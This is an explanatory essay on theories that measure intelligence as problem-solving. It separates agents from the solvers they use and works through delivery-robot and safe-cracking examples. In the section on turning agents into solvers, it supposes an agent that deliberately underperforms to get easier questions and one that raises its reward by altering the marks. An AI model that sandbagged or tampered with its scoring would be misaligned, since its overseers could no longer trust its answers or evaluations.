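# Intelligence as problem-solving, and the distinction between an agent and its solver

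## Problems, solvers and the search for a measure that does not depend on human likeness

One family of theories in artificial intelligence defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and holds that it can be computed as a number. The definition is meant to cover a person, a rat, a chess program and a machine that nobody has built yet, so it leaves out any comparison with how humans think or talk. Each theory must still specify what the number describes. A chess program stored on a disk has no goal. If it is installed in a robot that plays for a prize, the robot has a goal and acts on it, but the procedure for finding moves is the same. A theory can attribute the intelligence to the robot or to the procedure, and several of the disagreements between the theories come from that choice.

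### The basic terms

A *problem* is an instance together with a set of candidate answers and a rule that scores each answer. Suppose a courier has twenty addresses to visit. The list of addresses is the instance, every order of visiting them is a candidate answer, and the rule scores an order by the length of the route. A *solver* is a procedure that takes a problem and a budget and returns a candidate answer, such as a routine that always heads for the nearest address still on the list. A solver doesn't need goals of its own. The *budget* is the time, memory, energy or number of trials that the solver may use, such as one second on a laptop. Budgets matter because almost any problem of this kind can eventually be solved by trying every candidate answer. Twenty addresses allow about 2.4 quintillion orders, and a computer that checked a billion of them a second would take about 77 years.

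An *agent* is a system that receives observations, has a goal (its own or one assigned to it) and uses a solver to choose its actions. The courier firm's self-driving van is an agent, with cameras that register the traffic and an instruction to deliver everything by noon. The *environment* is whatever the agent observes and acts on, here the streets and the cars in them. A *policy* is a rule that maps what the agent has observed so far to its next action, such as "if the road ahead is shut, run the route-finder again and follow the new route".

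The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give a smaller example in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the Two Coins Game, which shows how little these words assume. The player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show (0, 1 or 2) and keeps both coins after a right guess. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. In this formalism the environment also issues a *reward*, a number that signals how good the agent's situation is. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads more than two times in three, guessing two heads is better, and over a long game a policy that keeps count and switches will overtake one that always guesses one head. Legg and Hutter leave open how the agent arrives at its guess, so it could be running an algorithm or be a human pushing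 buttons. Formally, their agent is identical to its policy and has no separate solver.

### The imitation game

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of machine intelligence in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In most later versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human. Turing expected that in about fifty years a computer would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right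 identification after five minutes.

Turing's imitation game was a clever way to avoid an argument about the word "think", but it has serious faults as a measure. The worst is that a machine does well by resembling a person, which sometimes means hiding what it can do. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the respondent is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but later in the paper he writes that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because its accuracy would otherwise reveal that it was a machine. A machine that adds correctly and immediately is better by any ordinary standard of problem-solving.

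Turing considered the objection that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does, and he called it "a very strong one". He answered that we need not worry about it if a machine can play the imitation game well anyway. That seems right for a machine that passes, but a measure of intelligence also has to cover machines that fail, and failing the game doesn't show whether a machine is stupid or merely unlike us.

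Machines now pass some versions of the Turing test. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a three-party test in which interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Both models had a "persona" prompt telling them to play a particular sort of person, and their performance dropped sharply without it. Such a prompt presumably doesn't make a model better at algebra or route-finding, so a score that depends on it this much mostly measures something other than problem-solving ability.

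The game also lacks a usable scale. Its result is pass or fail. The percentage of interrogators fooled could serve as a grade, but it would measure likeness to humans, so a machine far more able than any human could not raise its grade by showing that ability. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes one attempt at repair, Matthew Mahoney's proposal to score machines by how far they can compress text. Good compression requires good prediction of what comes next. The best programs of the time compressed English to about 1.5 bits per character, against roughly 1 bit for humans. Compression gives a proper scale, but the test material is still text written by people.

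Whether a machine passes for human depends partly on the judge. Legg and Hutter recall a human who failed a Turing test because, as one judge explained, no human being would know that much about Shakespeare. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the judge matters. They collected written answers to questions about short stories, paired each human answer with a model's, and asked both GPT models and more than 3,800 people to pick out either the human's answer or the machine's. They scored the judges by sensitivity, which is zero for guessing and rises as a judge separates the two sources better. On pairs that included an answer by GPT-5, people scored 0.77 when looking for the machine's answer and only 0.27 when looking for the human's. GPT-5 as the judge scored about 2.0 on both tasks. The text contained enough evidence to tell the sources apart,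 since a simple statistical model using features such as punctuation and typing errors did so with about 92% accuracy. The study used written answers rather than live conversations, so its numbers do not carry over directly to Turing's game.

Another objection, made by the philosopher Ned Block, is that passing Turing's test proves too little, since a machine with an impossibly large table of stored answers could in theory pass without any real intelligence. The objection has force, but Legg and Hutter are right that it applies equally to every test that looks only at outward behaviour, so it gives no reason to prefer another behavioural test to Turing's.

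### Problem-solving in the older definitions

The idea of measuring intelligence by problems solved is older than the computer programs it is now applied to. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy informal definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. In 1937, the psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". In 1985, Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, defined it as "the ability to solve hard problems". A statement that 52 experts signed in the 1990s also includes problem-solving in its definition, along with reasoning, planning and learning quickly.

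Bingham and Minsky both define intelligence as the ability to solve problems, but Bingham specifies "new" problems and Minsky "hard" ones. A problem can be new without being hard, like a child's first jigsaw, or hard without being new, so formal measures based on the two words differ. Definitions also differ over who or what does the solving. John McCarthy, another of the field's founders, called intelligence "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". In this definition, the goals and the acting belong to a larger whole, and intelligence is the part that computes, which is close to what "solver" means. Legg and Hutter summarize their collection of definitions in a sentence that puts the agent first: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

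That sentence is not the consensus of seventy authorities. Legg and Hutter already had a formal measure of this kind when they published the collection, and some of the entries fit it badly. V. A. C. Henmon, for example, counted "knowledge possessed" as part of intelligence, a criterion by which a library would be partly intelligent. The collection does show that problem-solving and success at goals were mainstream ways to talk about intelligence, among psychologists as well as engineers, before anyone formalised them.

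### What a measure should be

Legg and Hutter also listed properties for comparing intelligence tests, most of which fall under five requirements. A measure should be valid, meaning that it measures intelligence and not something related to it. Human IQ tests are not valid for machines, because a computer could have separate routines for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies, earn a respectable IQ and be almost useless at anything else. The tests' validity depends on no test-taker being built this way, which is a safe assumption for people.

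A measure should be graded, with a scale that runs from very feeble systems to superhuman ones. IQ is again a poor model, because it places a person relative to a population whose average is fixed at 100. Machines may differ by many orders of magnitude, and their population changes with every new generation of hardware. The measure should also be unbiased between kinds of system, which is hard to achieve. Rats, for example, learn some relationships far more easily by smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who tests them by sight will underrate them. The measure should be fully specified as well. Legg and Hutter fault a proposal by W. D. Smith on this ground, because it gave exact rules for scoring answers but left researchers to contribute the problems to a common pool.

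The fifth demand, that a measure be practical, quick and automatic to run, is in tension with the others. Legg and Hutter's own measure fails it because no computer can calculate the value. *Universal Intelligence* defends the measure by comparing it to the definition of randomness. A sequence is random if it has no regularity, and nobody can check for every regularity. But if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of checks, anyone could construct a patterned sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter therefore argue that it is better to define intelligence properly and accept that tests only approximate it. This is convincing as a point about definitions, but anyone comparing two machines must still use a finite set of problems, and an engineer can build a machine to do well on that set, just as one can construct a sequence to pass the checks.

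### Kolmogorov complexity

An unbiased, fully specified measure needs a way to determine how simple or complex a problem is without polling people. Ordinary intelligence tests implicitly rely on a notion of simplicity. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. Legg and Hutter point out that the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. Both rules fit the data, but the examiner marks 10 as correct because its rule is simpler.

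*Kolmogorov complexity* turns "simpler" into a number. It is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed *reference machine*, the universal computer on which one counts program lengths. For a string of binary digits x,

K(x) = min { l(p) : U(p) = x },

where U is the reference machine, p is a program and l(p) is its length in bits.

Two strings of the same length can differ by a factor of billions in complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints them. Suppose each string has a trillion binary digits, and the first is all zeros. A program for it needs only a short loop and the number one trillion, which takes 40 bits to write, so a few hundred bits should be enough. The second string records a trillion tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself can print it. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of n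 digits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ programs that are at least 20 bits shorter than n. Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 500,000 has a description that saves even 20 bits.

The choice of reference machine makes a limited difference. A second universal machine can run any program written for the first if it also has a translator, so switching machines adds at most the length of the translator, whatever the string. Ten thousand extra bits are negligible compared with a trillion, but they far exceed the length of a twenty-digit string, and the choice of machine can change which of two short strings is simpler. Another, practical obstacle is that K is not computable. Some of the short programs that might print x will run indefinitely, and no general method can tell which of them would eventually stop with the right output. Researchers who want a working test therefore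 use substitutes, such as a variant due to Leonid Levin that also takes a program's running time into account.

### Four measures and one ambiguity

Problem-solving can be measured numerically in at least four ways. The first treats intelligence as efficient search and scores a system by how small a share of the possible answers it tries before finding a good one. The second, Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, adds up an agent's expected reward over every computable environment, giving more weight to environments with shorter descriptions. The third scores a system by the difficulty of the problems it can solve, where difficulty is the effort needed to find a solution. The fourth, proposed by the AI researcher François Chollet, scores how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and its experience.

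All four need an answer to the question about the robot and its chess program. The courier's van may arrive late because its route-finder is poor, because its cameras missed a road sign, or because its owner allowed one second for planning when the job needed ten. The delivery record looks the same in each case, so whoever scores it has to decide whether the score applies to the van or to the route-finder.

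## The distinction between an agent and the solver it uses

John McCarthy's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) defines intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. The argument for scoring the route-finder and leaving out the van begins with this definition. By McCarthy's definition, a flat tyre reduces the van's ability to deliver but does not change its intelligence.

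People judge one another in much the same way. A grandmaster with a broken arm plays as well as before if somebody else moves the pieces. A grandmaster who takes a bribe to lose has a new goal, but probably needs most of the old skill to lose convincingly. The ability to find good moves doesn't change in either case. Even Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence through agents, say in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that intelligence "comes into effect when an agent has an objective to apply its intelligence to", which suggests that the intelligence was there before the objective. The best reason to credit the solver with intelligence is that it can stay the same while the goal, the body and the task change.

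McCarthy said where intelligence lies but didn't offer a way to measure it. Asked whether a solid definition exists that doesn't depend on human intelligence, he answered "Not yet", because nobody can characterise in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. But he did think efficiency mattered. Chess programs had reached grandmaster level by substituting huge amounts of computation for understanding, and he took this as evidence that their designers didn't understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. By his standard, a program that wins as often as another but does a million times more work is worse, so any measure of a solver has to account for how much computation it uses.

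*Intelligence as Computation* (2024) proposes to fill McCarthy's gap by characterising the computational processes that produce behaviour instead of the behaviour itself, on the grounds that behaviour is probably far more varied than the mechanism behind it, so the mechanism should be easier to describe. This seems right for a chess program, whose few pages of rules can generate more games than anyone could list. It is less obvious for a large neural network, whose mechanism includes billions of numbers that no person chose. The paper also allows that the right computational principles may differ between individuals, societies and cells, which would make it harder to build a single scale for all of them.

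### Sutton's changes to the definition

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), has defended McCarthy's definition for years and altered it twice. He first worried about the word "goal", because it isn't clear whether a thermostat that switches the heating on and off is trying to achieve anything. Andy Matuschak's notes *Rich Sutton* summarise Sutton's 2016 answer, taken from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that having a goal depends on the observer's stance. Someone who lives in the house does well to think of the thermostat as wanting 20 degrees, while someone repairing it does better to think about switches and wires. According to a summary of Sutton's 2020 comment, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, he therefore added that a system achieves goals if it is more usefully understood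 in terms of outcomes than mechanisms.

One can adopt the same stance towards a chess program on a disk and say that it wants to win, so the usefulness of describing a system as having goals can't sharply separate agents from solvers. The distinction has to depend on how the system is built, and in particular on whether it keeps observing and acting or returns an answer and stops.

Sutton (2023) later replaced one word and called intelligence the "domain-independent part of the ability to achieve goals". When a chess program looks up a memorised opening, it is doing computation, which falls under McCarthy's definition. Sutton's newer wording excludes the lookup because it is useless outside chess, but includes the program's general method for looking ahead through possible moves, which also works for draughts or for planning a delivery. Both definitions describe a part of an agent, and under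 both, intelligence is a matter of degree. In AIhub's interview *What is AI?* (2021), Sutton said that the ability "is not binary" and that cats are really intelligent.

### Problem solvers without goals of their own

The phrase "problem solver" is older than electronic computers. Post (1936), in *Finite Combinatory Processes*, began with a "general problem", meaning a class of specific problems, and defined its solution as something that answers each specific problem. For example, the general problem "Is this number prime?" includes the specific problem "Is 91 prime?" Post imagined a worker, whom he also called the problem solver, moving along an endless row of boxes. Following a fixed list of directions, the worker can mark the current box, erase its mark, step left or right, and check whether the box is marked.

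The worker can follow the directions without any interest in prime numbers. Post called the list of directions a solution, but it is close to what "solver" means here, since it turns every instance of the problem into an answer. In *Syntax Evolution*, Casares (2015) notes that Post's problem solver is equivalent to a Turing machine, the abstract computer that Alan Turing described in the same year. Casares reads both as founding computer science on the idea that solving problems and computing are the same thing.

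Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon built a working program, the General Problem Solver, and described it in *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1959). The program took a starting object, a target object and a set of operators that change one object into another. In a logic exercise, the objects were formulas and the operators were rules of inference. The program compared the current formula with the target formula, picked a difference, and looked in a table for an operator that reduces differences of that kind. If the operator didn't fit the current formula, the program set a subgoal of changing the formula until the operator fit. This method, *means-ends analysis*, is a way of searching through the states a problem can be in.

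The General Problem Solver had nothing to gain or lose from the formulas it worked on. Its user supplied the target, the operators and the table of differences, and it stopped when it found a derivation or ran out of things to try. Newell and Simon also wanted a theory of human thought, and Casares points out that in 1971 they still credited such a theory only if a program reproduced precisely how a person behaved on the same problems. So although the program's structure could apply to any problem solver, they partly judged it by its resemblance to people.

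### Casares's ranking of resolvers

*Problem Theory* (Casares, 2014) gives the most formal treatment of a solver in its own right. A problem consists of freedom and a condition. Casares writes it as x? P(x), which can be read as "which x satisfies P?". The freedom is that x may be anything, and the condition P is either true or false of each candidate. A *resolver* is a device that takes problems and returns solutions.

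Casares then distinguishes solving a problem from resolving it. A resolver *solves* a problem if it returns at least one solution and nothing that isn't a solution. It *resolves* a problem if it returns exactly the set of all solutions. For x² = 4, a resolver that returns only 2 has solved the problem, and one that returns 2 and −2 has resolved it. An impossible problem can't be solved, but it can be resolved by showing that it has no solutions. The problems a resolver solves are its *range*, and the problems it resolves are its *power*. Casares thinks range matters more in practice, since one solution is usually enough.

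Casares ranks five types of resolver, with survival as the main problem. A *mechanism* always produces the same behaviour, like some archaea that live only in a very stable environment. An *adapter* has several behaviours and switches when the current one fails, as a deciduous tree does with the seasons. A *perceiver* tries behaviours out in an internal model before acting, so a mistake that would kill an adapter happens only in the model. His example is a frog, which treats any small dark thing moving fast across its view as a fly. A *learner* also tries out different methods for resolving problems and keeps what works. A *subject*, the type in which he places humans, can transform the problem of finding a method into another problem, and at its limit can carry out any computation.

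Each type covers the problems of the type before it only under a stated condition. An adapter with ten behaviours doesn't necessarily beat a mechanism with one, because the ten may not include the mechanism's behaviour, and lacking it would be fatal in an environment that requires it. The ranking therefore compares what kinds of device could include others, and a badly equipped higher type can lose to a lower type that suits its environment.

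Problem Theory has a serious gap as a measure because its ranking sets no limit on the computing resources a solver can use. The highest rank is the ability to run any program, which a cheap laptop with unlimited memory has just as a supercomputer does. The theory can't distinguish a route-finder that needs a second from one that needs 77 years. The laptop example illustrates McCarthy's earlier complaint that the mathematics of what computers can do in principle is relevant to AI but misses its fundamental problems.

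Casares's examples also shift from solvers to agents. The definition covers any device that maps problems to solutions, but trees and frogs have bodies, act continuously and die if they fail. A precise model has to settle whether a frog is a resolver or contains one.

### A formal model

No single source defines agents and solvers as a pair. The following model is a reconstruction that combines Casares's resolver, a budget, and Legg and Hutter's loop of observations and actions.

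In symbols, a problem is p = (x, Y, u): the instance, the set of candidate answers and the scoring rule. For a solver S with a budget b,

S(p, b) = y, where y is in Y.

Casares's true-or-false condition is the special case in which u gives every candidate either 1 or 0.

An agent has four parts: a goal G, an interface I to the world, a memory M and a solver S. At each step t, it does the following:

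1. The interface delivers an observation, oₜ.
2. The memory combines oₜ with what it already held and produces a new state, mₜ.
3. The goal and the memory together pose a problem, pₜ = (mₜ, Yₜ, uₜ). The candidates Yₜ are the actions open to the agent, and uₜ scores each action by how well it would serve G if the memory's picture of the world were right.
4. The solver returns an action, aₜ = S(pₜ, bₜ), and the interface carries it out. The world changes, and the next step begins.

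The agent's policy is the combined effect of all this:

π(o₁, …, oₜ) = S((mₜ, Yₜ, uₜ), bₜ).

Legg and Hutter's formalism represents an agent only by its behaviour, which isn't enough to identify the agent's solver and goal. Suppose one robot has a perfect solver and the goal of delivering parcels early. Another has the goal of delivering them late and a solver that always picks the worst candidate. The two robots behave identically. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) makes this point, using "planner" for the solver and "reward" for the goal, and argues that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't remove the ambiguity. One has to look inside the robot, or at least swap its parts, to tell which solver it has.

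Which parts of an agent belong to the solver is also debatable. Sutton's 2023 scheme divides an agent into perception, a reactive policy, a value function that estimates how well things are going, and a model that predicts what actions will do, none of which is called a solver. In the reconstruction, perception falls under the interface and memory, and the reactive policy is part of the solver. The value function and the predictive model help determine the scoring rule uₜ, so a robot with poor foresight will pose itself the wrong problem and may then solve it perfectly. Someone who thinks foresight is the essence of intelligence will want to move it into the solver. The reconstruction permits this, since the solver could receive raw memories and make its own predictions, but the solver's score would then cover much more.

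### Turning each into the other

Adding a loop and a goal to a solver turns it into an agent. For example, a chess program becomes an agent if we connect a camera that reads the board and an arm that moves the pieces, and add an instruction to pose the problem "find the best move for White" every time the opponent has moved. The procedure that finds moves stays the same.

Unlike the program, the new agent can recover from errors, because each new problem starts from wherever its last action actually led. A delivery robot that recalculates its route after every stop can cope with a closed road that would ruin a route computed once in the morning. But the agent also faces new difficulties. Its own actions now determine which problems it meets, so a solver that scored well on an examiner's list may do badly on the positions it gets itself into. Errors can also accumulate. If a task has a hundred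 steps and one wrong step ruins it, a solver that is right 99% of the time finishes only about 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. Finally, an examiner tells a solver how long it has, but an agent has to decide for itself when to stop thinking, and its surroundings can change while it thinks.

Conversely, one can use an agent as a solver by rewarding it for right answers. The environment presents a problem, treats the agent's action as an answer, and gives a reward equal to the answer's score, so that rₜ = uₜ(aₜ). *Reward is enough* (Silver et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes a much broader version of this idea. Its hypothesis is that perception, language, learning and other abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward, so that none needs its own objective. Sutton said in his AIhub interview that the paper was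 about the problem, not methods of solving it. Reward defines success for the agent, and the solver's job is to find a way to achieve it.

The conversion works exactly when no answer affects any later problem or the way it is marked. An agent that maximises the total r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ then does best by giving the best answer it can find each time, because the total is largest when every term is largest. This reasoning fails if answers do affect later problems, as in the many computerised exams that give harder questions after right answers. Suppose an agent can earn 10 points on the present question and then 2 on a hard one, for a total of 12. If it deliberately gives a mediocre answer worth 6, it will get an easy question next and earn 9, for a total of 15. A capable agent maximising its total will give the mediocre answer, whereas a plain solver would give its best answer because it considers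 only the present problem.

An agent might also find a way to raise its reward without raising its score, for example by altering the marks. Whoever turns an agent into a solver can use all the agent's abilities, including looking things up and asking for clarification, but has to make sure that honest answers bring the agent the most reward.

### Two route-finders and two delivery robots

A small example shows which differences come from the agent and which from its solver. A robot starts at a depot on a straight street and has three parcels to deliver. The bakery is 200 metres east of the depot, the school 300 metres west and the clinic 900 metres east. The robot travels 100 metres a minute, hands over parcels instantly and needn't return to the depot.

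One robot, the thrifty robot, aims to travel as short a distance as possible. The other, the prompt robot, aims to keep customers from waiting. The prompt robot is scored in penalty points, where lower is better, and each minute of waiting at the clinic counts five times because the clinic's parcel is urgent.

There are also two route-finding procedures, and each robot can use either one. The greedy procedure builds a route one stop at a time, always adding the stop that is best at that moment. The exhaustive procedure tries all six orders and returns the best.

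| Solver | Thrifty robot | Prompt robot |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | bakery, school, clinic: 1,900 metres | bakery, school, clinic: 104 points |
| Exhaustive | school, bakery, clinic: 1,500 metres | bakery, clinic, school: 68 points |

Replacing the greedy solver with the exhaustive one improves each robot's route, as measured by its own goal. The thrifty robot saves 400 metres, and the prompt robot cuts its penalty by about a third. These gains come from the solver, since nothing else changed. Replacing the goal while keeping the exhaustive solver changes the route, but neither route is cleverer, because each is the best possible for its goal.

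Someone who looked only at distance would wrongly conclude that the prompt robot with the exhaustive solver was the least intelligent, because it travels 2,100 metres, further than either robot does with the greedy solver. With the greedy solver, both robots drive exactly the same route, so an observer might also wrongly conclude that they have the same goal. Their goals still differ, but the solver is too crude for the difference to affect the route.

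An error in the agent's memory can produce the same result as a weak solver. Suppose the thrifty robot has the exhaustive solver and a faulty map that puts the clinic 900 metres to the west. The best route on that map is bakery, school, clinic. The robot drives to the bakery and then to the school, where it learns that the clinic is in the other direction and turns round. It travels 1,900 metres in total, and its delivery record is the same as that of the robot with the greedy solver and a correct map.

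*Living Together* (2017) offers a rule for comparisons like these. If two agents have the same goal and the same information, the one that achieves the goal with fewer resources, such as energy, is more intelligent. For example, taking the direct path to fetch a ball is more intelligent than taking a detour. The two conditions rule out a different goal or a faulty map as the explanation for a difference between the agents. The rule fits the thrifty robot well. It doesn't quite settle the prompt robot's case, where the exhaustive solver drives 200 metres further and saves 36 penalty points, because it assumes that an agent either reaches its goal or doesn't. If goals can be achieved to different degrees, the comparison also requires deciding how many metres a penalty point is worth.

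The exhaustive procedure's advantage also depends on the size of the problem. With twenty addresses, the greedy procedure considers only 210 possible next stops, which takes almost no time. If the exhaustive procedure checks a billion orders a second, working through them in dictionary order, it still won't have changed any of the first seven stops after one second. A ranking of solvers therefore means little unless it specifies how much computation is available.

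### Whether goals and intelligence vary independently

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He called this the *orthogonality thesis*. By intelligence he meant roughly skill at working out which means lead to which ends, and that describes a solver. In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defended the narrower claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals very little. He made exceptions for goals too complex for the agent to hold and for goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an agent whose main goal is to be unintelligent probably won't stay intelligent.

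In the formal model, the basic claim looks nearly trivial. The goal and the solver are separate parts, so two goals and two solvers give four robots, and an engineer could build all of them. I think the claim is correct in this sense, and that people who reject it usually mean something richer by "intelligence", which includes seeing which goals are worth having. They may have a good case for using the word that way, but their usage isn't an objection to what Bostrom claimed about means and ends.

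In this model, intelligence and goals are also less independent than the picture of two perpendicular axes suggests. A chess program can't plan deliveries, so it doesn't work with every goal. Even a solver that accepts any goal may do much better on some than on others. In the robot example, the greedy procedure's route ranks second of the six possible orders for distance but last for the prompt robot's penalty points. It would be odd to say that the procedure has the same level of intelligence regardless of the goal. Any single number for its intelligence must average over goals, and the average depends on how much each goal counts. The only exception is a solver with an unlimited budget, because it finds the best answer under any scoring rule.

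A combination of goal and solver can be possible without being likely. Learning from reward can shape an agent's goal and its solver together, so a particular training method may produce only a small fraction of the possible combinations. Bostrom's thesis is about which agents could exist and doesn't predict which ones engineers will build.

### The objection from subgoals

A more fundamental objection is that no good solver is free of goals. The General Problem Solver made progress by setting subgoals. Casares's resolvers can turn a hard problem into several easier ones, and he observes that choosing how to do this is also a problem. Sutton claims in his list of insights that an agent shapes its higher-level thinking by posing subproblems for itself. A solver with limited time must keep deciding what to compute next, given what it has found so far and how much time remains. Such a solver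 looks very much like an agent whose observations are intermediate results, whose actions are computing steps and whose goal is a good answer.

The objection is right about how capable solvers work, but the distinction still holds because an ordinary solver's subgoals are about the problem it is given. The subgoal "make these two formulas more alike" is about formulas, and it disappears when the procedure returns its answer. That answer is the solver's only effect on the world. An agent's goal persists from one problem to the next, and the agent's actions change the world it will observe later.

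This reply depends on the solver having to work with the information and budget it was given. If its designers let it run experiments, search for missing data or rent more computers, the subgoal "find out whether the road is open" may mean sending a van to look, which is an action in the world. The solver still has no final goal of its own, but it now needs an interface, and probably a memory that outlasts the individual calculation, so it has most of the parts of an agent. A route-finder that reads a map and returns a list is clearly a solver, and a robot that roams the city for years is clearly an agent, but many intermediate cases are possible.

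### Proposals to build the solver alone, and another use of the word

Some researchers have used the distinction as a design principle. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a future in which very capable AI takes the form of many services, each doing a bounded task with bounded resources, without a single agent that pursues long-range goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" with one component that forms theories to explain data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, with both expressing how uncertain they are. Both designs are meant to offer the usefulness of a strong solver without an agent's goals. But turning a solver into an agent takes little work, so either design relies on people not adding the loop and the goal afterwards.

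In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018), Hector Geffner uses "solver" for a different contrast, dividing AI systems into learners and solvers. A learner, such as a neural network, trains slowly on many examples and then quickly answers inputs like those it trained on. A solver, such as a planning program, receives an explicit description of a problem and reasons its way to an answer from scratch. He compares learners to fast, intuitive thinking in people and solvers to slow, deliberate thinking.

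Both of Geffner's types count as solvers in the formal model, since a trained network that maps addresses to routes takes a problem and returns an answer, just as the exhaustive procedure does. They differ in when they use their budgets. If training a network takes 1,000 hours and the network then saves one minute per route, it recovers the training time after 60,000 routes. A large delivery company might plan that many in a morning, but a firm that plans one a day would need about 164 years.

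## Intelligence as efficient search

The exhaustive route-finder always returns the best route, using a method that takes no ingenuity. An even cruder program could put the addresses in a random order, measure the route and repeat until it found one that was short enough. The Orange County Science Institute's *Intelligence and Competency* uses this to object to defining intelligence as the ability to solve new problems. Random search will eventually solve any problem whose answers can be checked, so by that definition a random-number generator attached to a checker is intelligent.

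This is a good objection to any theory that counts only successes, such as Casares's ranking of resolvers. It doesn't apply to a theory that also counts how much search each success takes. With twenty addresses and one best order, random search needs about 2.4 quintillion tries on average. A solver that finds the same order after a few thousand tries saves almost all of that work, and one can equate its intelligence with the amount saved, so that random search scores zero.

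### Newell and Simon's problem space

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had helped to build the General Problem Solver, gave the classic statement of this view in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They held that stating a problem means specifying a test that recognises solutions and a generator that produces candidates. Chess is a problem because players have a test for a won game (checkmate) and a generator of legal moves, but no generator of winning moves.

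The generator works in a *problem space*, which consists of the states a problem can be in and the operations that lead from one state to another. Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A solver could try numbers for X until one fits. A better solver treats equations as the states, subtracting CX and then B from both sides and then dividing by A − C. It never takes a wrong step, because each operation preserves the solution and removes a difference between the current equation and the form "X = a number".

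If every state in a problem leads to ten others, there are ten billion possible paths after ten steps. According to Newell and Simon's *heuristic search hypothesis*, intelligent systems solve problems by generating symbolic expressions and modifying them step by step until one is a solution. Their resources are too limited to try every path, so they use whatever information they have to try promising candidates first. Newell and Simon generalised this from twenty years of experience with programs and admitted that they couldn't prove it.

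They concluded that a system is more intelligent if it needs less search to solve a problem. Some chess programs of the time examined a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom examined more than a hundred and played far better. They argued that something is a problem because solving it without intelligence would take a lot of search. They also thought brute force was unlikely to produce good chess, but the programs that McCarthy later complained about proved them wrong. Their standard for intelligence still holds despite that mistake, because a program can win even if most of its search is wasted.

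Newell and Simon also noted that if solutions are scattered at random through a space, no searcher can be more intelligent than another at finding them, though one may be luckier. Someone looking for a coin dropped in a field, for example, can do little more than avoid searching the same spot twice. For intelligence to help, the space must have some pattern, and the solver must be able to detect it and change what it tries next.

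### A score for the search saved

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, turned the comparison with unintelligent search into a formula. They wanted a measure that would apply to cells and tissues as well as to animals with brains. Their problem space has five elements, P = ⟨S, O, C, E, H⟩:

- S is the set of states, including the starting states and the goal states.
- O is the set of operators, which change one state into another, each at a cost.
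- C is the set of constraints, meaning the moves that are physically impossible in a given state.
- E is an evaluation, which assigns each state a value for the system.
- H is the horizon, the number of steps the system looks ahead.

Newell and Simon treated constraints and evaluation as part of the search strategy. Chis-Ciure and Levin include them in the problem space because, they argue, organisms often change them while solving a problem.

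The score is

K = log₁₀(τ_blind / τ_agent),

where τ_blind is the expected cost of reaching a goal state by a random walk, which picks among the permitted moves without bias, and τ_agent is the expected cost for the system under study. A system that does no better than chance scores 0, one that reaches the goal at a tenth of the cost scores 1, and one that does it at a thousandth scores 3. The cost can be time, energy or number of steps, as long as both searchers pay in the same currency. They must also face the same constraints, since a handicapped random walk would make any rival look clever.

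### A safe with a million combinations

Suppose a safe opens with three numbers, each from 0 to 99. Only one of the million combinations works, and the owner picked it at random. Dialling and testing a combination counts as one try. A blind searcher can go from any combination to any other, so its random walk amounts to dialling at random, and it needs about a million tries on average.

A burglar notices that the old mechanism clicks whenever one of the numbers is right. She runs through the settings of the first number until she hears the click, then does the same with the second and the third. Each number takes her 50.5 tries on average, which makes 151.5 in all, so

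K = log₁₀(1,000,000 / 151.5) ≈ 3.82.

She is about 6,600 times as efficient as blind search. On a silent safe, her skill would be useless. The best that she or any other safecracker could do is avoid repeating combinations, which would halve the expected number of tries and give a K of 0.30.

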